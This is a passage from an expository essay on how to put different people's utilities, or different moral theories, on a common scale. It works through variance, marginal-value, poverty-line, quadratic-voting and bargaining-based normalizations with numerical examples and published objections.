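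Rotation has no obvious bearing on whether a decision is fair. Each axis of the space represents an option, so a rotation replaces the utilities of options P and Q with mixtures of the two. Fairness does seem to require that relabelling the options makes no difference, but all three distances meet that requirement.

One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' illustrations counts against range normalization. Suppose one party gives one of six options a utility of 1 and the others 0. A second party, on the same scale, gives 1 to that option and one other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the second party to have more say, since it has as much say over the first option and more over the other. Half the range is 0.5 for both parties, so the largest-difference measure wrongly treats their say as equal. The sum of absolute differences doubles from 1 to 2, while the Euclidean distance rises by 26%,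 from 0.91 to 1.15, but the illustration gives no reason to prefer the smaller increase.

All three distances exclude mean-max and mean-min normalization. Reversing a party's preferences doesn't change its distance from the uniform line, but it can greatly change how far the best and worst options are from the mean. If five options are worth 100 to someone and the sixth is worth 0, the best option is 16.7 above the mean. For someone with exactly opposite preferences, it is 83.3 above the mean, so mean-max normalization gives the first person five times the weight of the second. Mean-min normalization favours the second person by the same factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the two patterns Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy and see no reason to treat rare, extremely good outcomes differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

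*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) scales utilities in a similar way. It subtracts each agent's mean utility and divides by the norm, or length, of the result to compare how far a lottery falls short of what different agents require.

### Influence as the power to change a decision

The second argument adapts the concept of voting power from the study of elections. A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result, assuming all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Since moral theories come with different credences, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine an electorate in which every voter represents the same tiny amount of credence. They then ask what happens when one theory gets a little more credence. The equivalent for people is a little extra weight for someone with Ann's preferences.

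Let S stand for the normalized totals before the change, which we don't know. Suppose option B leads option A by a margin d, and Ann prefers A to B by a gap of g. If her preferences receive a share p of the total weight and everyone else's share shrinks to make room, B's lead becomes

(1 − p)d − pg

A overtakes B if d is smaller than pg/(1 − p), which is almost exactly pg when p is tiny. So Ann changes the order of the two options only if B's lead was somewhere between 0 and pg. If f is the probability density of the lead near zero, the chance of this is

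f × p × g

Ann's chance of moving one option ahead of another is proportional to the gap between her utilities for them, because a stronger preference can overturn a larger lead. With f = 0.01 per point and p = 0.01, she has a 0.75% chance of moving Q ahead of R, where her gap is 75 points, and a 0.25% chance of moving P ahead of Q, where it is 25.

A person's overall chance of changing the decision is the sum of their chances for all pairs of options. Close contests among three or more options hardly matter when p is small, because their probability shrinks with p². If every pair is equally likely to be in a close contest for first place, the overall chance is proportional to the sum of the person's gaps, which is 800 for Ann and 560 for Bob. To give them equal chances, we therefore need mean-difference normalization, with r = 800/560 ≈ 1.43.

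The published proof multiplies the chance that B leads by the chance of a near tie between A and B, as though the two were independent, which gives the wrong constant. But if every pair is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place, the correct constant is also the same for every pair, so the conclusion still holds for any given decision.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not stop at the chance of changing a decision, because some changes matter more than others. On utilitarianism, it is far more important to prevail in a decision about whether a million people die than in one about whether to prick someone with a pin. They therefore multiply the chance of each change by the size of the resulting gain, which is g again:

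(f × p × g) × g = f × p × g²

Ann's squared gaps sum to 65,000 and Bob's to 31,200. For any utility function, the sum of squared gaps over all pairs is n² times the variance. Ann's variance is 65,000/36 = 1,805.6, as calculated earlier. Equalizing everyone's expected gain from a little extra weight therefore means equalizing their variances.

### The unit for measuring gains

The argument needs one more condition, because the size of a gain depends on the unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require gains to be measured on the same scale used to select the option. They call a normalization self-consistently fair if it gives everyone an equal expected gain on that scale.

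Suppose that we multiply Ann's utilities by a. Her preferences can now overturn leads that are a times as large, and each gain is also a times as large, so her expected gain is proportional to a² × 65,000. Bob's is proportional to b² × 31,200 if we multiply his utilities by b. These are equal when

b/a = √(65,000/31,200) = 1.44

which is r under variance normalization.

The condition decides the outcome in this example, although the paper remarks that it does not sound like a strong constraint. If we measured Ann's and Bob's gains on their original scales from 0 to 100, rescaling would affect only their chances of changing the decision. Equal expected gains would then require b/a = 65,000/31,200 = 2.08, and R would win instead of Q.

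The condition is reasonable because any other unit for comparing Ann's gains with Bob's would itself be an interpersonal comparison, which the normalization was supposed to supply. For the same reason, the proof shows only that Ann and Bob have the same expected gain on the variance-normalized scale, not that their lives would go better by the same amount.

The remaining assumptions concern what we know in advance. The first is that relabelling the options does not change the probabilities, so every pair of options is equally likely to compete for first place. The second is, roughly, that almost any pattern of totals is possible, so near ties can occur. To extend the result from one decision to many, the proof also assumes that an option's chance of being available does not depend on which other options are available.

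The other two assumptions are technical. First, the probabilities must be smooth enough for the density f to exist. This fails if everyone else is certain to be indifferent, because then even the smallest extra weight would decide everything. Second, the chance of changing a decision, per unit of extra credence, must be bounded by a quantity whose average across decisions is finite.

### Variance, mean difference and median deviation

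Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the three schemes on examples of moral theories and find no clear intuition in favour of any of them. The differences are easier to see with preferences that concern only a small part of the option set. Suppose there are 100 options, and Dana and Emil each give every option a utility of either 1 or 0. Dana gives a 1 to one option and Emil to 50.

| Scheme | Dana's s | Emil's s | Dana's weight relative to Emil's |
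|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.0995 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean-difference | 0.02 | 0.505 | 25 |
| Median-deviation | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

Dana prefers one option to the other in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, while Emil does in 2,500 of them. To have the same chance as Emil of changing a decision, she needs 25 times his weight, which mean-difference normalization gives her. Under variance normalization she changes decisions a fifth as often as he does, but each change is worth five times as much to her on the normalized scale. The choice between the two schemes depends on whether influence means only how often people get their way or also how much it matters to them when they do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the second meaning more natural.

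Dana's case also shows a drawback of all three normalizations. Suppose there were a million options and she still cared about only one. Compared with someone who likes half the options, she would have about 500 times the weight under variance normalization, 250,000 times under mean-difference normalization and 500,000 times under median-deviation normalization. In a decision about that one option, she could outvote hundreds of people under variance normalization and hundreds of thousands under median-deviation normalization.

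A defender can reply that she has no influence over anything else. Still, the result resembles the one Sophie's case was meant to exclude. Variance normalization reduces the influence of an absolutist theory that forbids a large share of all options, but it increases the influence of a theory that forbids only one very unusual act. A small credence in that theory could settle whether to perform the act. Variance normalization limits this effect much better than the other two schemes do, and this reason to prefer it does not depend on either proof.

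Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a different reason: variance normalization is the only method that both of their arguments support. They describe their conclusion as tentative in the introduction, but in the final paragraph they call variance normalization "the uniquely best statistical normalization method". Stuart Armstrong, who searched with them for a principled scale, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

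The agreement between the two arguments is some evidence for variance normalization, but the second argument is stronger. Its squares come from multiplying the chance of a change by its size, which has a clear rationale, while those in the first come from choosing Euclidean distance, for which the case is weak. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, also find the second argument more compelling.

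### When preferences are correlated

The least realistic part of the second argument is the assumption that every pair of options is equally likely to nearly tie for first place. People's preferences are usually correlated, so some options have no chance of winning. In the example, Ann and Bob both rank S last. If the wider group resembles them, S will never come close to first place, yet the proof assumes that a near tie between S and P is as likely as one between Q and P.

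The argument doesn't have to rely on this assumption. Let h(x, y) be the probability density of a near tie for first place between options x and y. The expected gain from a little extra weight is then proportional to

Σ h(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y))²

with the sum running over all pairs. If h is the same for every pair, this is the variance multiplied by a constant. If only P, Q and R can contest first place, and each pair of them is equally likely to do so, Ann's total is 16,250 and Bob's is 5,600. Bob's relative weight rises from 1.44 to 1.70. Q still wins, but the scale no longer gives everyone equal variance across the six options.

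Stronger correlations cause a more serious problem. Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a park and whether to build a museum, which gives it four options. The residents are almost evenly divided about the park, but nearly all want the museum. One newcomer wants the park and doesn't care about the museum. Another opposes the museum and doesn't care about the park. Each likes two of the four options and dislikes the other two, so their variances are equal and variance normalization gives them the same weight. But the first could easily affect the result, while the second has almost no chance of doing so.

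Using the true probabilities would equalize their expected gains by giving the museum's opponent much more weight. The more unpopular a person's cause, the more weight they would need, and few people would accept that as fair. A person's scale would also depend on what everyone else wants, which is not true of variance normalization.

Keeping the ignorance assumptions avoids this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adopt them deliberately, by analogy with the usual definition of voting power. A voter in a district that always elects the same party has the same vote as everyone else, even though it almost never changes the result. On this interpretation, variance normalization gives people an equal say in the rules of the decision, before anyone knows who agrees with whom, but not necessarily equal influence on actual results.

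*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the ignorance assumptions as "relatively strong". It also summarizes the theorem as showing that variance normalization makes all parties equally likely to change the outcome, but that is a property of mean-difference normalization. Under variance normalization, Dana is less likely than Emil to change the outcome, though their expected gains are equal.

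### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises an objection that concerns sequences of choices. Suppose that a decision-maker has 50% credence in each of two moral theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. She will then face a choice between going up and going down, with these values:

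| | Up, on T₁ | Up, on T₂ | Down, on T₁ | Down, on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the argument favours T₁ | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument favours T₂ | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If she normalizes variance within each decision, she will follow the theory she has more credence in, as always happens with two theories and two options, so she will go up in both cases.

If T₁ is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour T₁, so her plan of always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The figures are the same if T₂ is true. Her plan therefore has a lower expected value than always going down, whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't compare values on T₁ with values on T₂, so she can't defend her plan by pointing out that the theories lack a common scale.

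The objection is strong against rescaling within each decision, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively favour. It applies equally to range normalization and any other scheme in the table of nine rules that would rescale each theory's values this way. It is weaker against the single fixed scale that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer. Both theories have the same variance across the two decisions combined, so the numbers in the table can stay as they are. If the argument favours T₁, going up instead of down gains 1 unit on T₁ and loses 3 on T₂. Weighted by credence, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 1.2, so she goes down.

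Gustafsson considers a scale that covers every plan available at the start and objects that it makes the decision-maker's choice depend on options she can no longer reach. A scale that covers all possible options needs a probability distribution over them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that her past priors should determine what she ought to do now. He also cites Pivato's (2022) review of *Moral Uncertainty*, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, for the complaint that this distribution has no independent justification.

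The two proofs do not settle which variance to equalize when one choice leads to another. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes equalizing the average variance across time steps.

### Whether theories are owed fairness

Even if variance normalization equalizes influence, someone might deny that moral theories ought to have equal influence. It is difficult to see how one could be unfair to a theory such as Kantianism in the way one can be unfair to a person. If little is at stake in a decision according to some theory, an accurate scale should reflect that.

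Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They think a decision-maker could still have two other reasons to give theories equal say. She might want to prevent theories on which almost everything is at stake from controlling her choices, even if she accepts that the stakes on those theories really are higher. Or there might be no fact about how the theories compare, and she still has to decide.

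MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord rely on the second purpose. They restrict variance normalization to theories that have no common scale, and suggest utilitarianism and prioritarianism as an example. Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight if it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose it values a life at the square root of the number of years lived, while utilitarianism values it at the number of years. Assuming that the two theories agree about the value of saving one life does not give them a common scale, because the exchange rate depends on whose life is saved. If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, its value is 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, the values are 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. One prioritarian unit would therefore equal 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, and there is no more reason to set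 the scale by one case than by the other.

If there is no correct exchange rate between the theories, a scale that gives them equal variance cannot misrepresent the stakes, so the charge of inaccuracy fails. But to conclude that she must give the theories equal influence, the decision-maker still needs the premise that a decision method should be neutral between them.

The position is almost reversed for people. They can have a claim to equal treatment, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the "utility monster", a person with preferences so strong that everyone else's would hardly count. A group could reasonably refuse to let such a person control its decisions. But it is much harder to maintain that there are never facts about who has more at stake. Variance normalization, like range normalization, would count an objection to the night bus equally whether it came from a sleep disorder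 or a dislike of the bus's colour. Its defenders can appeal to the principle behind equal votes, but then the option with the highest total may not be the one that does the most good.

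## Marginal-value normalization and the case for a common resource

One way to tell a severe sleep disorder from a dislike of the night bus's colour is to ask how much each objector would pay to keep the bus off the street. Marginal-value normalization applies this idea by dividing each person's utilities by what an extra dollar, or one more unit of some other resource, is worth to them. For a sum as small as a dollar, the divisor s is almost exactly the slope of the utility function at the person's present wealth w, which economists write as u′(w) and call the marginal utility of money.

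### Why the sum equals willingness to pay

Suppose that a project would raise someone's utility by a small amount Δu, and let v be the most they would pay for it. Paying v lowers their utility by about v × u′(w), so they break even when

v = Δu / u′(w)

The right-hand side is also their normalized gain. If the project makes them worse off, v is negative and its size is the compensation they would need. The sum of everyone's normalized gains is therefore total willingness to pay minus total compensation needed, which cost-benefit analysis uses to judge a project.

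In Ann and Bob's case, $100 is worth 4 points to Ann and 1 point to Bob. If every further $100 is worth as much as the first, a point is worth $25 to her and $100 to him. Replacing Q with R costs Ann 75 points, or $1,875, and gives Bob 40 points, or $4,000, for a net gain of $2,125. Bob could pay Ann $2,000 to accept R, and both would prefer that to Q. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, connects cost-benefit analysis to this kind of test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks introduced. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay.

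For large changes, normalized utility can differ from willingness to pay. Take someone with $10,000 whose utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, and a project that is as good for them as doubling their money. Their utility rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and dividing that by their marginal utility of 1/10,000 per dollar gives about $6,931. They would pay at most $5,000 for the project and would want at least $10,000 to go without it. The three figures agree if a dollar is worth the same to a person at every level of wealth. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) uses this case to illustrate what a common unit of utility would be.

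Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* uses the phrase in a different sense, because the players in its game pay in utility rather than money. Ann and Bob would each give up 100 points of utility to get their best option instead of their worst, and range normalization treats these sacrifices as equal. In money, Ann would pay $2,500 and Bob $10,000, so marginal-value normalization counts Bob's sacrifice as four times as large.

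### The advantage of a local scale

Most real decisions change people's lives only slightly, so it seems reasonable to base the scale on small changes. The commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who suggested the equal dollar makes this argument for using it with moral theories. The billions of lives that determined the result in Sophie's case under range normalization would no longer affect the scale, nor would Bob's change of mind about T.

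One objection, raised in a reply in the same thread, is that the value of a dollar is a purely local property, so two very similar utility functions can receive very different weights. For example, if an extra $100 were worth 1 point to Ann instead of 4, r would fall from 4 to 1, and P would win instead of R. Yet her attitudes to the six options would be the same, and the change of 3 points is small on a scale where those options span 100.

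The commenter answers that a person's attitudes to large sums set a minimum on what a dollar is worth to them, especially if they can gamble. Suppose another $1,000,000 would be worth 100 points to Ann. A dollar could buy her a one-in-a-million chance of it, worth 0.0001 points, so an extra dollar must be worth at least that much. But this minimum is too low to help decide between 1 and 4, since it implies only that $100 is worth at least 0.01 points to Ann.

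### A hundredfold weight for the rich

The main objection is that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money. Suppose two people have the same utility function of wealth, ln w, and one has $10,000 while the other has $1,000,000. The slope of ln w is 1/w, so an extra dollar is worth 0.0001 to the poorer person and 0.000001 to the richer one. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the poorer person's utilities by 10,000 and the richer person's by 1,000,000, which gives the richer person 100 times the weight.

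The extra weight also applies to things that money doesn't buy. Suppose a new flight path has to pass over one of their homes, and the noise would lower either person's utility by 0.002. The poorer person would pay about $20 to avoid it and the richer person about $2,000, so the planes fly over the poorer person's home. They would still fly there if the noise bothered the poorer person fifty times as much, because the normalized loss would be 1,000 for the poorer person and 2,000 for the richer one.

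The figure of 100 assumes that the two logarithmic functions were already on a common scale. Someone who rejects all interpersonal comparisons could deny this, as Lionel Robbins did when he argued that nobody can demonstrate that an extra dollar matters more to the poor. Rejecting these comparisons answers the objection to the scheme, but it also leaves no grounds for saying that a dollar matters equally to everyone or that the scheme measures who gains more.

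Undoing the division doesn't remove every advantage of wealth. Franklin argues in *Respecting Equality in Economic Option Appraisal* that even after an adjustment for diminishing marginal utility, standard welfare economics favours policies that lengthen the lives of better-off people, because a year of life contains more utility for someone who can consume more during it. Franklin proposes valuing everyone's future years equally, which requires a moral judgement about lives and not just a different unit.

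### Negishi weights in climate models

Some models of climate policy give richer regions extra weight in this way. The models estimate the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, then calculate which policy maximizes the total utility of all regions over time. They assume that each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the last, so without further constraints, the chosen policy would move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

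Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights. The economist Takashi Negishi showed that a market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income at that equilibrium. Applying these weights is the same operation as marginal-value normalization. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes the weights as multiplying the effect on a person's utility by that person's wealth, which is exact if utility is logarithmic.

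According to Stanton, modellers first run the model with no weights and no trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they calculate how much an extra dollar of consumption is worth in each region, and set the region's weight to the inverse of that number. They then run the model again with these weights fixed.

The two people with $10,000 and $1,000,000 show why this stops redistribution. If a planner divides their combined $1,010,000 to maximize the unweighted sum of ln w, each gets $505,000. With Negishi weights, the planner maximizes

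10,000 × ln a + 1,000,000 × ln b, where a + b = 1,010,000

The solution is a = 10,000 and b = 1,000,000, so each person keeps what they started with. On this scale, any existing distribution is ideal.

Stanton objects that the models apply diminishing marginal utility across time but cancel it across regions. They discount future consumption at the rate ρ + ηg, where ρ is a preference for the present, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar for future people five times as rich as we are counts a fifth as much as a dollar for us, even before applying the preference for the present. Yet a dollar for people today who are five times as rich as the poor counts the same as a dollar for the poor. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) notes that economists have studied weights across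 regions far less than the discount rate, which weights welfare across time.

### Leaving redistribution to other policies

The modellers defend the weights by arguing that climate policy is the wrong tool for correcting global inequality. Stanton quotes Keller and colleagues, who concede that large transfers to poorer regions would greatly improve welfare but say that, without the weights, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Cost-benefit analysts can make the same argument within a country. If a project gives the richer person $1,000 and costs the poorer person $500, the government can build it, tax the richer person $700 and give that money to the poorer person. Both are then better off than if the government had rejected the project to protect the poorer person.

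This defence holds if the transfer happens. If it doesn't, the poorer person loses 0.051 units of utility and the richer person gains 0.001. In a criticism that Stanton also quotes, Amartya Sen calls the compensation test "either redundant or unconvincing". It is redundant when the winners compensate the losers, because everyone then gains, and unconvincing when they don't, because the losers are still worse off even though they could have been compensated.

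Equal weight for every dollar needs no such promise if a government has already distributed wealth so well that moving a dollar between any two people would do no good. A dollar is then equally valuable in everybody's hands. According to the economist Paul Samuelson, many earlier economists held that dollars spent in the market deserve equal ethical weight only after such a redistribution. A country with an effective tax system might come close to this distribution. The world has no common tax authority, so this defence of equal weights is weakest for climate policy, where modellers rely on it most.

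Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, accept that Negishi weights separate climate change from global wealth inequality, but show that this separation doesn't select a single efficient policy. Climate change and climate policy themselves make some regions richer and others poorer, so the right weights depend on who is entitled to what at the start. They consider entitlements ranging from a right to pollute to a right to live without pollution. A modeller who wants to leave distribution aside still has to choose among these entitlements.

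Stanton suggests publishing results both with and without the weights. That wouldn't determine which is correct, but it would show policymakers how much a recommendation depends on treating the present distribution of income as fixed.

### Parties with little use for money

Money is a problematic choice of resource when the parties are moral theories. The best objection comes from the commenter who proposed the equal dollar, who points out that dollars may not matter under some theories. If an extra dollar has no value under a theory, the theory's s is zero and dividing by it is impossible. If an extra dollar has almost no value, the theory gets an enormous weight.

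Sophie's absolutist theory could easily be in this position. Suppose that a dollar saves 1/5,000 of a life on her utilitarian theory and lowers the chance of one lie by one in a billion on her absolutist theory. Saving a family of five is then worth $25,000, or $24,750 after multiplying by her 99% credence in utilitarianism. Avoiding one lie is worth $1 billion, or $10 million after multiplying by her 1% credence in absolutism. The theory with 1% credence therefore still determines the result, and she must not lie, although the number of people she would have to save to justify lying falls from about 200 million under range normalization to about 2,000.

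The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a small share of everything one owns, since a theory is less likely to be indifferent to all of it. A theory that gives these resources no value might also be harmless, because it wouldn't conflict with other theories over how to use them. This is a good answer for decisions about how to spend money, but it doesn't help at Sophie's door, because the absolutist theory requires telling the truth, which uses none of these resources.

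A second problem arises if the scale changes as the money is spent. If a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money devoted to it, then receiving less makes each additional dollar more valuable to it. This lowers its weight, so it receives even less, and in the limit it gets nothing. The commenter concludes that the equal dollar is a sane approach to value learning (inferring what someone values) but not to moral uncertainty.

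Unequal credences start the spiral. Suppose that two theories both have logarithmic utility and start with $50 each, and that Sophie gives them credences of 40% and 60%. Multiplying credence by weight gives 0.4 × 50 = 20 for the first theory and 0.6 × 50 = 30 for the second, so the best division of the $100 is $40 and $60. If she keeps recalculating the weights from each new division, the first theory's share falls to $30.77, then $22.86, and after ten rounds it is less than $2. With equal credences, the division would stay the same however unequal the starting amounts, just as Negishi weights preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Both effects occur because the scale depends on what each party currently has.

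### A scale fixed at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, avoid that dependence by measuring the value of a dollar at the same level of consumption for everyone. They call this level z and interpret it as a poverty line. A person's scale is

s = u′(z)

so the two people with logarithmic utility get equal weight, and an extra dollar counts 100 times as much for the poorer one. The weights differ only if people have different attitudes to risk.

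Their argument begins with Harsanyi's weighted sum, in which person i has an unknown weight αᵢ. They add one principle, that transferring money from someone above the line to someone below it never makes things worse, provided both stay on their own side. If Ann is just below z and Bob just above it, moving a dollar from Bob to Ann must not lower the total, so α_Ann × u′_Ann(z) must be at least α_Bob × u′_Bob(z). If Ann and Bob swap places, the reverse inequality must hold. The two quantities are therefore equal, so each person's weight αᵢ must be proportional to 1/u′ᵢ(z).

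The proof requires that nobody is risk-seeking. Otherwise, an extra dollar could be worth more to someone far above the line than to someone below it, and no set of weights would satisfy the principle.

To see the effect of risk attitudes, let z be $10,000 and compare a person whose utility is ln x with one whose utility is −1/x, where x is consumption. The second is more risk averse. Offered a coin flip between $5,000 and $20,000, the first would accept $10,000 instead and the second only $8,000. After normalization, an extra dollar is worth the following amounts:

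| Consumption | Less risk averse (ln x) | More risk averse (−1/x) |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 | 4 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $30,000 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Everyone below the line has priority over everyone above it. A more risk-averse person has greater priority when poor and less when well off. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this reasonable because risk aversion makes bad luck worse and good luck less valuable.

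Fleurbaey and Zuber contrast this with legal scholar Matthew Adler's version of the zero-one rule, which gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the poverty line a utility of 1. Suppose one person's utility on this scale is x/z and a more risk-averse person's is √(x/z), where x is the person's money and z is the poverty line. Near the line, an extra dollar adds twice as much utility for the first person. If the first person were just above the line and the second just below it, the rule would therefore move money from the second to the first. With the ordinary best-to-worst version, Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that some combinations of preferences lead the planner to give nearly everything to one person, even when there is enough for everyone to escape poverty. Under their own scale, nobody stays below the line if there is enough to bring everyone up to it.

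This protection does not extend above the line, however. In the table, moving a dollar from the more risk-averse person at $20,000 to the other at $30,000 raises the total, because the gain of 0.33 exceeds the loss of 0.25. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that no rule can both respect unanimous preferences over gambles and approve every transfer from richer to poorer, unless everyone has the same attitude to risk. They admit that their own rule can be harsh, since it leads to incomplete health insurance for sick people above the line if illness makes people more risk averse.

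Choosing the line is therefore a judgement about who deserves priority, and moving it changes the relative weights of people whose attitudes to risk differ. For the two people in the table, 1/u′(z) is z and z², so raising the line from $10,000 to $20,000 doubles the more risk-averse person's weight relative to the other's. The scale also assumes that a dollar at the line is worth the same to everyone, including someone with expensive medical needs, unless the measure of consumption allows for those needs.

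Fleurbaey and Zuber have a second argument for the scale, which doesn't require everybody to dislike risk. It assumes that a population facing a shared risk is worse off if its members are more risk averse, and that there is a level of consumption at which adding one more person to a population living at that level is neither good nor bad. This gives each person a value of

[u(x) − u(z)] / u′(z)

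If both people in the table face the coin flip between $5,000 and $20,000, the less risk-averse person's expected value is 0 and the other's is −2,500, as the argument requires. But everyone below z now has a negative value, so adding a person there lowers the total. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest thinking of z as the level below which life is not worth living. An ordinary poverty line is surely much higher than that, since many people below it have good lives. This makes the first argument more convincing, although it leaves the choice of z open.

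### Equal budgets of voting credits

Another way to avoid giving the rich more weight is to use a resource that everyone has in equal amounts. Some voting systems give each voter the same number of credits to divide among several issues. The effect of this equal budget depends on how many credits a vote takes. If each vote takes one credit, everyone can cast the same number of votes. But a voter who thinks a vote is equally likely to change the result on any issue will put every credit on the issue they care about most, so their votes won't show how much the other issues matter to them.

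Under quadratic voting, v votes on an issue cost v² credits, so each additional vote costs more than the last. Let g be the voter's stake in an issue, meaning the utility gap between winning and losing it. If each vote is equally likely to change any result, the voter does best by casting votes in proportion to their stakes. With a budget of B credits, the number of votes on an issue is

v = √B × g / √(Σg²)

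where the sum runs over all the issues. A voter with 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4 casts 6 votes on the first issue and 8 on the second, at a cost of 36 + 64. A voter with stakes of 5 and 0 casts 10 votes on the first and none on the second.

The budget equalizes the sum of squared stakes, Σg², across voters. If a voter's stakes in separate issues add up, and every combination of results counts as one option, that sum is four times the variance of the voter's utilities. Equal budgets then have the same effect as variance normalization, though voters who know which issues are close have reason to spend their credits differently. Dividing utilities by the value of one more credit gives the same scale, because that value is proportional to √(Σg²).

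A voter with stakes of 30 and 40 would cast the same 6 and 8 votes as the voter with stakes of 3 and 4. If their utilities were already comparable, an extra credit would be worth ten times as much to the first voter. The equal budget prevents a rich voter from outbidding a poor one, but it also gives no extra influence to someone with ten times as much at stake in every issue.

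## Scales set by a fallback outcome, and bargaining solutions

A person's stake in a decision depends partly on what will happen otherwise. A resident who will probably get a night bus anyway gains little when the council approves one. Several schemes therefore measure gains from a fallback outcome and treat everyone's gain over it as equal. The simplest, mean-max normalization, uses an option drawn at random as the fallback and equalizes the difference in utility between that fallback and each person's best option.

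### A random option as the fallback

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds mean-max more appealing than the other schemes he compares. He doubts that the worst option should matter, as it does in range normalization, and suspects that giving it a role invites extortion. He sees no meaning in mean-min normalization, which equalizes the distance between a complete disaster and a random choice.

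The main objection to both schemes is still that they treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose flatmates must choose one of six colours for their kitchen. Hannah hates orange and likes the other five equally, while Omar loves orange and dislikes the other five equally. Mean-max normalization gives Hannah five times as much weight as Omar, and mean-min normalization does the reverse.

If the flatmates would draw lots unless they agreed, Hannah would have a stronger bargaining position, because a random colour would suit her five times out of six. A defender of mean-max could use this to justify her greater weight. Without that fallback, it is hard to see why being easy to please should give her five times Omar's weight.

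### A random dictator as the fallback

Armstrong himself later pointed out, in *Best utility normalisation method to date*, that the random option is not well defined. An agent that produces random text will type a one-character command more often than a two-character one, even if each command leads to a single outcome. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether the first should count once or twenty times. Copying an option changes the average, and infinite option sets cause further problems. He considers it an even more fundamental problem that a random choice may land on options nobody wants.

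The random-dictator scale avoids these problems. For Ann and Bob, its fallback is a coin flip between P and R. Deleting S, T and U, which could never win, therefore leaves r at 1.67. Under mean-max normalization, the same deletion raises r from 1.17 to 1.25, the value at which P and Q tie.

The lottery only sets the scale, so the group can still choose a compromise that no dictator would pick. Suppose three friends each have a different favourite restaurant, which they value at 1, and share a second choice, which they each value at 0.5. Each friend values every other restaurant at 0. The lottery is worth 1/3 to each friend, so everyone's s is 2/3. The shared second choice wins with a total of 1.5/(2/3) = 2.25, against 1/(2/3) = 1.5 for any favourite.

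Armstrong concedes that the scale may count a majority twice. Suppose someone has 90% credence in one moral theory and 10% in another, and the theories favour different options. The random dictator picks the first theory's favourite 90% of the time. If g is the gap between the two options on a theory's own scale, the outcome falls on average 0.1g short of the best option for the first theory and 0.9g short for the second. Dividing each theory's utilities by its shortfall makes the first theory's gap nine times as large as the second's. Weighting by credence multiplies that ratio by nine again, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1.

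The same happens with ten people of equal standing if nine of them agree. Suppose nine friends want a steakhouse and the tenth wants a vegetarian restaurant. Each rates their own favourite 1 and the other side's 0, and an Italian restaurant gets 0.95 from each of the nine and 0.9 from the tenth. With equal ranges, the Italian restaurant wins by 9.45 to 9. On the random-dictator scale, s is 0.1 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the tenth, so the steakhouse wins by 90 to 86.5. The size of the majority counts twice, first in moving the fallback towards the steakhouse and again in the sum.

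Armstrong mentions some obvious repairs but finds that they all have continuity problems. For example, leaving credences out of the final sum would restore the odds of 9 to 1. But with three or more theories, a theory could then keep substantial weight as its credence approached zero and lose all of it at zero.

### Nash's rule as a scale

The schemes so far equalize the gain that each party could make if it got its way. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested using the actual outcome instead, by equalizing the distance in utility between each party's best option and the one the group selects. The commenter then noticed that this would favour whoever was already doing well. A party close to its best option has its utilities divided by a small number, which increases its weight and brings it closer still.

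Measuring upwards from a fallback reverses the effect, because a party that gains more then has a larger divisor and less weight. This is how the Nash bargaining solution works. It selects the option x* with the highest product of gains over the fallback d, which is also the option with the highest sum of their logarithms:

log[u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(d)] + log[u_Bob(x) − u_Bob(d)]

The slope of log g is 1/g. Starting from x*, a small change that adds a to Ann's utility and b to Bob's therefore changes the sum by about

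a / [u_Ann(x*) − u_Ann(d)] + b / [u_Bob(x*) − u_Bob(d)]

No available change can make this positive, or x* would not have the highest product. Close to the solution, Nash's rule therefore agrees with a weighted sum in which each person's scale is

s = u(x*) − u(d)

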